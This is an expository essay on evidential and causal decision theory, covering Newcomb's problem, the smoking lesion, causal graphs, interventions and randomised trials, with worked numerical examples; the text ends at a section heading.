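# Causal and correlational information in decisions: Newcomb's problem, interventions and self-locating evidence

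## Newcomb's problem and the two ways of valuing an act

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what its choices will lead to. The usual rule is to weight the value of each possible outcome of an act by its probability if the agent performs the act, and then pick the act with the highest weighted average. The "if" in that rule can concern either what the act indicates or what it would cause.

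In most everyday choices the two readings agree. A student's studying for an exam is evidence that she will pass, because studying makes a pass more likely. But one event can be evidence of another without causing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias. If the first toss lands heads, that is evidence that the second will too, although the first toss has no effect on the second. An act can likewise be evidence of an outcome it does not cause, and then the agent has to know which reading to use. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), which uses the first reading, the agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility when the act is treated as evidence about outcomes. Under causal decision theory (CDT), which uses the second, the agent should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected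 utility and ignore what the act merely indicates. The dispute between the two theories grew out of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about two boxes.

### The two boxes

The physicist William Newcomb invented the puzzle in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a clear box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor with a very good record has already forecast the agent's choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing and left the box empty if it expected two-boxing. The agent knows all of this except the forecast.

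| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In Nozick's original problem, both boxes were opaque, and he gave no figure for the predictor's accuracy, saying only that the agent has "enormous confidence" in it. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, made one box transparent to simplify the explanation and set the predictor's accuracy at 90 percent, a convenient number for the calculations below. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, states some conditions that the story leaves implicit. The predictor is equally accurate about people who take one box and people who take two. It fills the boxes before the agent starts deliberating, and nothing the agent thinks or does afterwards can change their contents. The agent cares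 only about the money from this one episode and values each extra dollar equally.

### Two arguments

The argument for one-boxing uses conditional probability and expected utility. A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The conditional probability of a state S given an act A, written P(S | A), is the probability that S and A both hold divided by the probability of A. If 100 people have taken one box and 90 of them found the million, we can estimate the conditional probability of the million given one-boxing at 0.9. Utility is a number that measures how much the agent wants an outcome, and expected utility is an average of utilities weighted by probabilities. The philosopher Michael Titelbaum gives the example of a share that will sell for $100 after a good earnings report and $10 after a bad one. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in a good report should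 expect a price of 0.6 × $100 + 0.4 × $10, or $64.

The expected-utility argument then runs as follows.

1. Given that the agent takes one box, the probability that the million is there is 0.9. Given that the agent takes both, it is 0.1.
2. The worth of an act is the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities given the act.
3. By that measure one-boxing is worth far more than two-boxing.
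4. A rational agent picks the act that is worth most. So the agent should take one box.

The dominance argument uses no probabilities at all.

1. The million is already in the opaque box or already absent, and the agent's choice has no influence on which.
2. If it is there, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 and taking one yields $1,000,000.
3. If it is absent, taking both yields $1,000 and taking one yields nothing.
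4. When one act does better than another in every possible state, and the choice has no influence on the state, a rational agent picks the better act. So the agent should take both boxes.

Dominance reasoning needs the clause about influence. Without it, the reasoning permits a well-known mistake, in which a student decides that she will either pass or fail, that studying is wasted effort in both cases, and that she may as well go out. Studying is the worse option whether she passes or fails, but it makes her more likely to pass. Everyone therefore agrees that dominance applies only when the states are independent of the acts. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* traces the split between EDT and CDT to the kind of independence required. A state is probabilistically independent of an act if supposing the act doesn't change the state's probability, and causally independent if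 the act has no influence on it.

In Newcomb's problem, the presence of the million is causally but not probabilistically independent of the choice. Many of the readers whose letters Scientific American (1974) discussed objected that the dominance argument assumes probabilistic independence. One way to meet this objection is to redraw the table, as Schmidtz and Wright do, with the columns "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong". One-boxing then pays $1,000,000 in the first column and nothing in the second, while two-boxing pays $1,000 and $1,001,000. Neither row dominates, and the first column has a probability of 0.9 whatever the agent does. But the new columns are not causally independent of the choice, because the prediction has already been made and the agent's choice makes it right or wrong. Redrawing the table therefore cannot settle the dispute, since one must first decide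 which kind of independence matters.

### The evidential formula

EDT gives the second premise of the one-boxer's argument its general form. The value V of an act A is

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A, S)

where Σ means "add up over all the states S" and u(A, S) is the utility of performing A when S obtains. This is the decision theory that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey set out in 1965, and the word "cause" appears nowhere in it. At 90 percent accuracy, with utility measured in dollars, the two acts come out as follows.

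V(one box) = 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000

V(both boxes) = 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000

The gap is so wide that the predictor could be much worse and EDT would still favour one box. Write R for the predictor's accuracy. One-boxing has the higher value when

R × 1,000,000 > (1 − R) × 1,001,000 + R × 1,000

which simplifies to 2,000,000 × R > 1,001,000, or R > 0.5005. A predictor that does barely better than a coin is good enough. Neal builds on this low threshold to argue that Newcomb's problem need not be science fiction: ordinary statistical patterns in people's histories could plausibly supply that much foresight. (He thinks the right choice in such realistic cases is to take both boxes.)

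The figure of 0.5005 holds only if the predictor is equally accurate with one-boxers and two-boxers. The philosopher David Lewis's *Why Ain'cha Rich?* gives a condition that doesn't need this assumption. For EDT, one-boxing has the higher value whenever the credence in the million given one-boxing exceeds the credence in it given two-boxing by more than 0.001, the ratio of the thousand to the million. A high success rate does not guarantee such a difference. Suppose 99 people in every 100 take one box, and the predictor forecasts one-boxing for everybody. It is right 99 percent of the time, but the million is in the box for one-boxers and two-boxers alike. The choice is therefore no evidence about whether the million is there, and an EDT agent who knows the predictor's method takes both boxes.

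### The causal formula

CDT needs a formula in which the probabilities do not shift with the act. The version due to Lewis starts from dependency hypotheses. A dependency hypothesis is a complete hypothesis about how outcomes depend causally on the agent's acts. In Newcomb's problem two of them matter. On K1 the million is in the box, so that taking one box would yield $1,000,000 and taking both would yield $1,001,000. On K2 the box is empty, and the yields would be nothing and $1,000. The agent does not know which hypothesis is true, but its present choice cannot make either of them true. The causal expected utility of an act is then

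U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A, K)

with the sum running over the dependency hypotheses K. The formula looks almost like the evidential one, and the difference lies in a single term: P(K) stands where an evidential theorist would write P(K | A). Neal quotes Lewis's insistence that it is "essential" to use the unconditional credences. With the conditional ones back in place, the sums would again give 900,000 and 101,000.

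Let p be the agent's credence that the million is in the box. Then

U(one box) = p × 1,000,000

U(both boxes) = p × 1,001,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000 = p × 1,000,000 + 1,000

CDT values two-boxing at exactly $1,000 more than one-boxing, whatever p is. The predictor's accuracy still affects p, through what the agent expects itself to do. With a 90 percent predictor, an agent who is 99 percent sure of taking one box should have a credence of 0.892 in the million, and an agent who is 99 percent sure of taking both should have a credence of 0.108. The first agent values one-boxing at $892,000 and two-boxing at $893,000, while the second values them at $108,000 and $109,000. As the CDT agent makes up its mind to take both boxes, it comes to expect much smaller winnings, but one-boxing never looks better.

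| Accuracy of the predictor | EDT value of one box | EDT value of both boxes | CDT advantage of both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500,000 | 501,000 | 1,000 |
| 50.05% | 500,500 | 500,500 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 900,000 | 101,000 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 990,000 | 11,000 | 1,000 |
| 100% | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Some people find the bottom row absurd because they think that if the predictor cannot err, the agent is choosing between a million and a thousand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal theorists answer that a one-boxer who is certain of a million would still have done better by taking both boxes.

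The philosopher Brian Skyrms reached nearly the same formula by a different route. His K's are full descriptions of the relevant factors outside the agent's influence. Within each K he averages over the factors C that the act may affect:

U(A) = Σ P(K) × [ Σ P(C | K and A) × u(A, K, C) ]

The expression in brackets still uses conditional probability, but this is harmless because K fixes everything the agent can't affect. Any remaining correlation between A and C should therefore reflect A's causal effect on C.

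An older version, which the philosopher Robert Stalnaker proposed in a letter to Lewis in 1972 and Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in 1978, works with counterfactuals, statements about what would happen if the agent were to act in a certain way:

U(A) = Σ P(if A were done, O would result) × u(O)

Here the sum runs over the outcomes O. Since the choice does not affect what is in the box, the probability that the agent would get $1,000,000 by taking one box is the probability p that the million is there. The probability that it would get $1,001,000 by taking both is also p. The two sums are therefore the same as before and still differ by $1,000.

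In Lewis's account, one-boxers rely on indicative conditionals ("if I take one box, I will be a millionaire"), while two-boxers rely on counterfactual ones ("if I were to leave the clear box behind, I would end up $1,000 worse off than I am going to be"). The causal argument depends on holding the past fixed when evaluating the counterfactual. Lewis excludes "back-tracking" counterfactuals, which reason from the act to a different past ("if I were to take one box, the predictor would have foreseen it, and the million would be there"). With these, the counterfactual formula would give one-boxing the higher value.

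The two causal formulas agree whenever there is a fact about which outcome each act would produce. Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* gives an example in which they disagree because there is no such fact. Someone offers, for $100, a bet that pays $1 if a coin lands heads. Suppose there is no fact about how the coin would land if the agent took the bet. Then "I would lose $99" and "I would lose $100" are both false, and the agent's credence in each is zero. The formula that uses these counterfactuals therefore values the bet at zero, as though it were harmless. Lewis's dependency hypotheses avoid this result because they can specify chances. The chance of heads would be one half if the agent took the bet, so the bet is worth minus $99.50. Newcomb's problem doesn't depend on such cases, and the versions of CDT agree about it.

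### Signs, causes and cancer

Neither formula can be used to show that its own "if" is the right one, so the two camps argue from cases. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a case that two-boxers favour, in which the agent has a friend who saw the opaque box being filled and can signal which choice would pay more. She will signal "both" whether the box is empty or full. The agent therefore knows her advice without seeing the signal, and can follow it even if there is no such friend.

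An EDT agent that knows what is in the box also takes both, since its choice is no longer evidence about the contents. This has an odd consequence, which the same textbook credits to Skyrms. Suppose the predictor threatens to reveal the contents unless the agent pays $100,000. An agent that refuses will see inside and take both boxes, and the predictor has probably foreseen this, so refusing is worth $101,000. Paying and then one-boxing is worth $800,000. EDT therefore favours paying $100,000 to avoid learning the contents. Causal theorists call this sort of thing "managing the news", a phrase Gallow repeats in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*.

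One-boxers have other replies besides the taunt that they end up richer. *Two-boxing is irrational* argues from what a two-boxer is trying to achieve. An agent who has decided to take both boxes expects about a thousand dollars, and the only aim that could justify the decision is to get more than it would have got by one-boxing. According to the paper, this is not an intelligible aim to act on.

Some of the pull towards one box may also come from doubt that the choice has no influence on the contents. Schmidtz and Wright would take both boxes if they knew there was no influence, but would take one if they could not rule it out. Both choices are consistent with CDT, and a small doubt is enough to justify taking one box. An agent might give credence e to a third dependency hypothesis, on which the contents somehow respond to the choice, so that one-boxing would yield $1,000,000 and two-boxing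 $1,000. Compared with two-boxing, one-boxing then gains $999,000 with probability e and loses $1,000 with probability 1 − e, so it is better when e exceeds 0.001. A CDT agent therefore takes both boxes regardless of the predictor's accuracy only if it is more than 99.9 percent sure that the predictor's success involves no such influence. Anyone who becomes less sure about two-boxing when the predictor is flawless may be responding to this doubt, and may not disagree with CDT.

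The best-known case without an uncanny predictor, and a useful one for that reason, is the smoking lesion. It is based on a suggestion made in the 1950s by the statistician R. A. Fisher, which tobacco companies promoted. Smoking does cause cancer, but suppose that it did not, and that the two were correlated only because an inherited lesion both disposes people to smoke and gives them cancer. An agent who enjoys smoking and knows all this is deciding whether to smoke. She either has the lesion or does not, and smoking is more pleasant in both cases, so CDT favours smoking. EDT appears to favour abstaining, at least if smoking is still evidence of the lesion for someone who already knows how much she wants to smoke. Many people find that verdict much harder to accept than one-boxing. Abstaining would spare the agent evidence that she has the lesion, but it would also deprive her of a pleasure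 and would not change her risk of cancer.

Other versions of the problem draw the same reaction. *Egan and Agents* discusses a case in which eating chocolate does not cause migraine but is an early effect of the bodily state that does. The paper considers it clear to anyone without training in decision theory that a migraine sufferer should keep eating chocolate. Schmidtz and Wright retell a case from Nozick in which Joe does not know which of two men is his father. One man carried a heritable disease associated with an inclination toward academic life. Joe would like to be an academic but considers athletics because athletes are less likely to be that man's sons. Nozick thought it would be wild to choose a career that way, since nothing Joe does now can change who his father was.

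The agent, however, can no more influence the contents of the opaque box than Joe can influence his parentage. In both cases the act is correlated with an outcome it does not cause. The strength of the correlation cannot explain why people react differently to the two cases, because either story can be told with a correlation of any strength. Someone who takes one box and would also smoke therefore has to find some other difference between the cases, while someone who takes both boxes has to explain why a correlation reliable enough to predict the outcome should not guide the choice. Both have to say what, apart from its strength, makes a correlation between an act and an outcome relevant to the choice.

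## Observing an act and setting it: causal graphs

The same correlation can have different sources. Smoking and cancer might go together because smoking causes cancer or because a single gene causes both, and a table of how often they occur together could look the same in either case. Probability theory alone cannot express the difference. In *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2009) gives the example of mud and rain. One can write in the language of probability that the two are correlated, but not that mud does not cause rain. Unlike causation, correlation is symmetric. Francis Galton noticed this in 1888 when he compared the lengths of people's forearms with the sizes of their heads and found that, once he had scaled the two measurements properly, each predicted the other equally well.

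The joint distribution of a set of variables gives the probability of every combination of their values. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, calls a concept associational if the joint distribution is enough to define it, and causal if it is not. For instance, the joint distribution of symptoms and diseases contains no information about whether removing the symptoms would cure the disease. To work that out, we also need to know what would change and what would stay the same if somebody intervened. A causal graph is a compact way to write this information down.

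### Graphs and equations

A causal graph has one point for each variable and an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. It contains no cycles, meaning that the arrows never lead from a variable back to itself. X's parents are the variables with arrows into X, and its descendants are the variables that can be reached from X by following the arrows. Whether an effect counts as direct depends on which variables the graph includes. Adding a variable for tar in the lungs, for example, would replace an arrow from smoking to cancer with one from smoking to tar and another from tar to cancer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) takes the absence of an arrow between two variables to mean that neither directly affects the other, and uses a double-headed arrow to mark any common cause that the graph leaves out.

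The graph shows what depends on what, but not how. Structural equations supply the rest, with one equation for each variable that has parents. The encyclopedia's example is a gas grill whose knob, gas level and flame each run from 0 (off) to 3 (high), while the other causes are either 1 (yes) or 0 (no):

gas level = gas connected × knob

flame = gas level × igniter

how well the meat is cooked = flame × meat on the grill

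With the gas connected, the knob at 3, the igniter pressed and the meat on, the flame is at 3 and the meat comes out well done. In each equation, the right-hand side determines the left, not the reverse.

Suppose someone overrides the usual mechanism and sets the flame to low, perhaps by pouring kerosene into the grill and lighting it. We represent this by replacing the equation for the flame with "flame = 1" and leaving the other equations alone. The meat comes out rare, but the gas level stays at 3. By contrast, a cook who merely sees a low flame, and knows that the gas is connected and the igniter pressed, should conclude that the knob is on low. Observing the flame gives information about both its causes and its effects, while setting it changes only its effects.

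To allow for chance, each equation includes an error term, which stands for every influence on the variable that the model omits. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, writes the smoking lesion problem in this form: a person's genes and other factors determine whether she smokes, and her genes, her smoking and further factors determine whether she gets cancer. The error terms must be independent of one another, so if something else, such as stress, affected both smoking and cancer, the model would need a separate variable for it.

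### Where correlations come from

When the error terms are independent and the graph has no cycles, the probabilities satisfy the Causal Markov condition, which means that each variable is independent of everything that is not its effect, conditional on its direct causes. Stern, in *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, illustrates the condition with sales of sunscreen and ice cream, which rise and fall together. The weather screens off this correlation, which disappears among days with the same weather.

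The condition can fail. If we recorded the weather only as "warm" or "cool", high sunscreen sales on a warm day would suggest that the day was very warm, and so would still be evidence of high ice cream sales. Some pairs of quantum measurements are correlated even though no local common cause screens off the correlation. Many researchers assume the condition holds for ordinary variables that are distinct and measured finely enough.

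If it holds, a correlation between two variables has one of three sources:

- One variable causes the other, directly or through intermediate steps.
- The two have a common cause.
- The two have a common effect, also called a collider, and its value is known.

The last is the least familiar. Stern explains it with Fiona, who eats lunch at one restaurant and dinner at another. The restaurants have different suppliers, so a contaminated lunch is no evidence about dinner. The next day she has food poisoning. She calls the lunch restaurant, which confirms that its food was fine, so she should now be more confident that the dinner was bad.

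Some invented figures show how large the effect can be. Let each meal have a 10 percent chance of being contaminated, and suppose that contaminated food always makes Fiona ill and nothing else does. Before she falls ill, the probability that dinner was contaminated is 0.10 whatever she learns about lunch. Her illness raises it to 0.10 / 0.19, or about 0.53. If she then learns that lunch was clean, it rises to 1, and if she learns that lunch was contaminated, it falls back to 0.10. The suppliers have no more to do with each other than before. Lunch has become evidence about dinner only because Fiona knows about an effect they share. (Stern uses correlations of this kind to construct new Newcomb problems.)

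Tracing the paths between two variables in a larger graph shows whether the graph allows them to be correlated. A path is a sequence of arrows that connects the two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Whether a path is open or blocked at an intermediate variable depends on the directions of the arrows there and on what is known.

| Arrows at the middle variable | Example | Middle variable unknown | Middle variable known |
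|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | knob → gas level → flame | open | blocked |
| Common cause | sunscreen ← weather → ice cream | open | blocked |
| Common effect | lunch → illness ← dinner | blocked | open |

Knowing a descendant of a common effect also opens the path. For example, a doctor's note about Fiona's illness would be almost as useful to her as the symptoms. A single blocked point blocks the whole path. If the known variables block every path between X and Y, they "d-separate" X and Y, and the Causal Markov condition implies that X and Y are independent given those variables.

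An open path between two variables allows them to be correlated but doesn't guarantee it. For example, a drug might help patients through one mechanism and harm them exactly as much through another, so that taking it is uncorrelated with recovery. Researchers who infer graphs from data usually assume that such exact cancellations don't occur, an assumption called faithfulness.

### Deleting a factor

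The Causal Markov condition also allows the joint distribution to be written as a product, with one factor for each variable given its parents. For the smoking lesion, which in Stern's version ("Big Tobacco's Dream") is a genetic condition, the graph is

smoking ← gene → cancer

With g for whether a person has the gene, s for whether she smokes and c for whether she gets cancer, the product is

P(g, s, c) = P(g) × P(s | g) × P(c | g)

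The middle factor describes how people normally come to smoke or abstain. If something outside the model settles whether a person smokes, that factor no longer applies. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, accordingly define an intervention, written do(s), as the removal of that one factor:

P(g, c | do(s)) = P(g) × P(c | g)

Wherever the variable appears as a parent in another factor, it takes the value the intervention sets. Here smoking appears in no other factor, because it has no effect on cancer.

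Conditioning works differently. It keeps all three factors, discards the cases in which s has some other value, and rescales the rest so that their probabilities add up to 1. Adding up over the people with and without the gene gives the two probabilities of cancer:

P(c | s) = Σ P(g | s) × P(c | g)

P(c | do(s)) = Σ P(g) × P(c | g)

The two sums weight the genetic groups differently. Observing that someone smokes makes it more likely that she has the gene, so the first sum uses P(g | s). Making her smoke does not change that probability, so the second uses P(g). The evidential and causal formulas for expected utility differ in the same way. The evidential formula weights each dependency hypothesis K by P(K | A), and the causal formula weights it by P(K). The gene, which the agent cannot affect, corresponds to K.

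In a causal graph, intervening on smoking removes every arrow into it and leaves the arrows out of it intact. Observing an act and setting it give the outcome the same probability if every open path from the act to the outcome begins with an arrow out of the act, but the probabilities can differ if some open path begins with an arrow into the act, as the path through the gene does.

### The smoking lesion in numbers

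Suppose that half the population has the gene. Carriers smoke with probability 0.8 and everyone else with probability 0.2. Whether or not they smoke, carriers get cancer with probability 0.5 and everyone else with probability 0.05. In a population of 1,000, the expected numbers are as follows.

| | Carriers (with cancer) | Non-carriers (with cancer) | Rate of cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who smoke of their own accord | 400 (200) | 100 (5) | 205 / 500 = 0.41 |
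| People who abstain of their own accord | 100 (50) | 400 (20) | 70 / 500 = 0.14 |
| Everyone, if an intervention makes all smoke | 500 (250) | 500 (25) | 275 / 1,000 = 0.275 |
| Everyone, if an intervention makes all abstain | 500 (250) | 500 (25) | 275 / 1,000 = 0.275 |

Smokers get cancer almost three times as often as abstainers, entirely because four in five smokers carry the gene, compared with one in five abstainers. Intervening on smoking doesn't change anyone's genes, so the cancer rate is 0.275 in both of the last two rows.

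Let smoking be worth +1 to the agent and cancer −10. EDT uses the conditional probabilities:

V(smoke) = 1 − 10 × 0.41 = −3.1

V(abstain) = −10 × 0.14 = −1.4

CDT uses the probabilities under intervention:

U(smoke) = 1 − 10 × 0.275 = −1.75

U(abstain) = −10 × 0.275 = −2.75

EDT favours abstaining and CDT favours smoking. CDT favours it by 1, the value of the pleasure, just as it favoured two-boxing by the $1,000 in the clear box.

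With these utilities, abstaining is worthwhile if it goes with a fall of more than 0.1 in the probability of cancer. EDT applies that threshold to the difference between people who smoke and people who abstain, which is 0.27, while CDT applies it to the difference between the two interventions, which is zero. Sjölander's version allows smoking to cause some cancers as well. If smoking added 0.05 to everybody's risk, the observed difference would grow to 0.32 and the difference between interventions to 0.05, and CDT would still favour smoking. If it added 0.15, CDT would also favour abstaining, because the risk caused by smoking would exceed the threshold.

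Everitt and colleagues avoid the smoking story because we now know that smoking causes lung cancer. In their version, a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats, and an agent has to decide whether to stroke a kitten. Their figures are nearly the same as those above, but the harm comes from the parasite itself. Under EDT, stroking the kitten is worth −7 and refraining −2, while under CDT stroking is worth −4 and refraining −5.

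When an act has no effect on the outcome, the probability of the outcome under intervention is its overall rate. In the smoking example, this lies halfway between the two conditional probabilities only because smokers and abstainers are equally numerous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which Cheryl has a potassium deficiency on a fifth of days. The deficiency makes her likely to eat a banana and likely to have a migraine (probability 0.9 for each, against 0.1 on other days). The probability of a migraine is about 0.65 given that she eats a banana and 0.12 given that she doesn't, but it is 0.26 whether an intervention makes her eat one or prevents her from doing so. The probability under intervention is much nearer the lower figure because she has no deficiency on most days.

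### Newcomb's problem as a graph

The predictor in Newcomb's problem cannot respond to the choice itself, which comes later, so it must rely on something that comes earlier and also influences the choice. This might be the agent's character, education or brain state. Call it the agent's disposition. There are then two routes from the disposition to the payoff:

disposition → prediction → contents of the opaque box → payoff

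disposition → choice → payoff

Sjölander draws a more detailed graph with the same general shape. It has no arrow from the choice to the prediction, because the prediction comes first, and none from the prediction to the choice, because the agent does not know the prediction.

Two paths connect the choice with the contents of the box. One goes forward through the payoff, and it is blocked because the payoff is a common effect of both and the agent doesn't yet know it. The other goes back to the disposition and then forward through the prediction. This path is open and accounts for the whole correlation.

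Suppose that half of all agents are disposed to take one box, that the predictor always reads the disposition correctly, and that nine agents in ten act in accordance with their disposition. The predictor is then right 90 percent of the time. Conditioning on one-boxing raises the probabilities of a one-boxing disposition and of the million from 0.5 to 0.9, and conditioning on two-boxing lowers both to 0.1. The expected values under EDT are therefore $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing, the same as before. An intervention on the choice cuts the arrow from the disposition to the choice, so the probability of the million stays at 0.5 for either act. The expected values under CDT are therefore $500,000 for one-boxing and $501,000 for two-boxing.

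The graph also helps with a complaint that the problem is badly specified. Neal reports that Wolpert and Benford argued in 2011 that it has two interpretations. In one, the predictor is accurate about each kind of chooser. In the other, the prediction is probabilistically independent of the choice. Neal objects that the second interpretation removes the predictor's skill, which is the defining feature of the problem. In the graph above, the prediction and the choice are correlated through the disposition and become probabilistically independent only after the intervention.

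This graph closely resembles the one for the smoking lesion, with the disposition in place of the gene. If the graph is right, anyone who wants to one-box and also to smoke cannot justify the difference by saying that only one of the correlations comes from a common cause.

The causal verdicts come out this way only if the agent treats the act as an intervention. Hitchcock (2015), in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, traces this reading of CDT to a 1994 paper by Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour. Glymour and Meek, in *Conditioning and Intervening*, hold that much of the quarrel between the two camps is misplaced, because it turns on whether one conditions on an event or on an action that brings the event about. Stern makes the second option visible by adding a variable to the graph, "intervene to smoke", with an arrow into smoking:

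intervene to smoke → smoking ← gene → cancer

Smoking is now a common effect of the gene and the intervention. As long as the agent doesn't yet know whether she will smoke, the path from the intervention to the gene is blocked, so the intervention is no evidence about the gene or about cancer. An agent whose options are interventions can therefore follow the evidential rule and reach the causal verdict. In *Intervening is Conditioning*, Huber likewise argues that probabilities after an intervention can count as a kind of conditional probability. It remains disputed whether the choices people actually make are interventions.

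### What a randomised trial measures

R. A. Fisher, whose suggestion about smoking inspired the lesion story, also helped develop the standard method for measuring the effects of an intervention. In a randomised trial, a coin toss or similar chance process determines who receives the treatment. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person's education and health insurance normally influence whether she takes a drug for high blood pressure, but they do not influence the coin. Randomisation therefore removes the usual arrows into the treatment, just as do(x) does.

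In a hypothetical trial, a coin assigns half of 2,000 people from the population described above to smoke and half to abstain, and all of them comply. About 500 people in each group carry the gene, since the coin is as likely to land heads for a carrier as for anyone else. Each group has about 275 cases of cancer, a rate of about 0.275. A survey of the same population would find rates of 0.41 among smokers and 0.14 among non-smokers. The survey estimates P(cancer | smoking), and the trial estimates P(cancer | do(smoking)).

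Fisher's method relies on the Causal Markov condition. If patients who receive the drug recover more often than those who receive a placebo, researchers conclude that the drug works. They assume that if a coin toss alone determines who gets the drug, treatment would be correlated with recovery only if it affected recovery.

When a trial is not possible, a survey can sometimes replace it. Suppose researchers test everyone for the gene. The cancer rate is 0.5 among carriers and 0.05 among non-carriers, whether or not they smoke. Averaging these rates, weighted by each group's share of the whole population, gives 0.275 for both smoking and abstaining. The general rule is Pearl's back-door criterion, which requires variables that are not effects of the act and that block every path beginning with an arrow into the act. Once those variables are held fixed, conditioning on the act and intervening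 on it give the same probability.

Choosing which variables to hold fixed requires some knowledge of the graph, because holding the wrong one fixed can create a correlation where there was none. A study confined to people with food poisoning would find that bad lunches tend to go with good dinners. Researchers who mistook this correlation for an effect might conclude that a bad lunch makes a bad dinner less likely.

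### Why correlations do not fix the graph

It would be convenient if one could read the graph off the data and then compute the effects of any intervention. In general this is impossible, and the smoking lesion shows why. Consider a rival theory on which smoking causes a genetic mutation and the mutation causes cancer:

smoking → gene → cancer

Suppose half the population smokes, smoking raises the probability of having the altered gene from 0.2 to 0.8, and the gene affects cancer as before. Every combination of smoking, gene and cancer then has the same probability as in the original story. But an intervention that makes someone smoke now raises her risk of cancer to 0.41, and one that makes her abstain lowers it to 0.14. Under CDT, smoking would then have a value of −3.1 and abstaining a value of −1.4, so CDT and EDT would both recommend abstaining.

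No survey of these three variables, however large, could distinguish the two graphs. In both, smoking and cancer are correlated, and the gene screens off the correlation. The same is true of a third graph, in which cancer affects the gene and the gene affects smoking. Graphs that imply the same independences form a "Markov equivalence class", and probabilities alone identify at most the class. We can exclude the second and third graphs using background knowledge, since people inherit the gene before they smoke or fall ill.

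Some causal structures do produce a distinctive pattern of correlations. If two variables are independent at first and become correlated once a third is known, as with lunch, dinner and illness, then the third is their common effect, provided that faithfulness holds and there are no hidden common causes. If the order of the variables in time is also known, more can be inferred. According to a theorem of Pearl's, the probabilities then determine the whole graph if only earlier variables can cause later ones, every combination of values has nonzero probability, no common cause is missing, and no arrow is superfluous. Under certain assumptions about the form of the equations, the direction of an arrow between just two variables can also be inferred. All these results depend on causal assumptions. Pearl considers this unavoidable, because observation alone cannot test every assumption on which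 a causal conclusion rests.

A 90 percent record of correct predictions in Newcomb's problem is likewise compatible with each of three causal graphs. Everitt and colleagues leave out a separate disposition and treat the contents of the box as a hidden state with an arrow to the choice. Sjölander's graph has no such arrow. This difference does not affect the result of an intervention, because intervening on the choice cuts the arrow into it on either graph and leaves the probability of the million at 0.5. The third graph has an arrow from the choice to the contents. The probability of the million would then be 0.9 under do(one box) and 0.1 under do(both boxes), and CDT would recommend taking one box. Neal's version of the problem rules out this third graph by stipulating that the predictor fills the boxes in advance, is part of the physical world and cannot see the future directly. A two-boxer's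 confidence that the choice makes no difference to the contents has to come from facts like these rather than from the predictor's record.

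## Are choices interventions?

In the calculations above, CDT treats the act as set from outside the model. That description fits the coin toss in a randomised trial, but it is less clear that it fits a person's decision, because the gene or disposition that influences other people's behaviour may influence that decision too. Glymour and Meek argued in 1994 that evidential and causal theorists follow the same rule of choice and recommend different acts only because they disagree about whether a decision is an intervention.

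### One rule, different options

The shared rule is Jeffrey's: choose the option with the highest expected utility, conditional on taking it. The two camps apply it to different options. A one-boxer compares "I take one box" with "I take both". A two-boxer compares "I intervene to take one box" with "I intervene to take both". The intervention is the extra variable added to the graph in the previous section, which nothing else in the graph affects and which fully settles the act. The rule is then

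V(decide on A) = Σ P(S | decide on A) × u(decide on A, S)

and its verdict depends on where the decision sits in the causal graph.

With the predictor that is 90 percent accurate, an agent who conditions on the act expects $799,000 more from one-boxing than from two-boxing, while an agent who conditions on the intervention expects $1,000 more from two-boxing.

Stern explains in *Correlation, Causation, and Choice* why a causal theorist might welcome this. Two-boxers usually have to admit that they expect to end up poorer than if they took one box, which conflicts with the truism that people should choose the option they expect to leave them better off. If the options are interventions, the conflict disappears, because an agent expects to be $1,000 better off intervening to take both boxes than intervening to take one. Vassend (2022) is warier of such reconciliations. He points out in *Sometimes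 It Is Better to Do Nothing* that EDT and CDT no longer differ if both sides may justify their probabilities in any way they like.

Pearl also builds a decision theory on interventions, but he considers it common sense that a deliberating agent should always treat her act as one. Stern (2019) notes in *Decision and Intervention* that Glymour and Meek take no stand on this. They think an agent should work out what causal process produces her decision, then follow the advice of causal decision theory if the decision is an intervention and of evidential decision theory if it is not.

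Sometimes it is easy to tell whether a choice is an intervention. Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, describes Moriah, who wants yellowish skin for a zombie costume. Iron deficiency causes both yellowish skin and fatigue, so yellowish skin is evidence of fatigue. But Moriah will use dye, and her Halloween plans are unrelated to her iron levels. Her decision is therefore an intervention on the causal graph of these variables, and she can ignore the correlation with fatigue.

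Hitchcock developed the proposal in 2015 and also recommended what he calls "causal decision metatheory", which is the use of a causal model to make explicit both the causal assumptions in a decision problem and the question at issue. He also extends the approach to agents with exotic evidence, which is evidence an agent has, before choosing, about something the choice affects. According to *Decision and foreknowledge*, his theory departs from orthodox CDT only in such cases. Hitchcock considers only agents who are certain of a single causal model, including its probabilities. When agents lack that certainty, conditioning on an intervention can go wrong.

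### An agent who trusts the predictor

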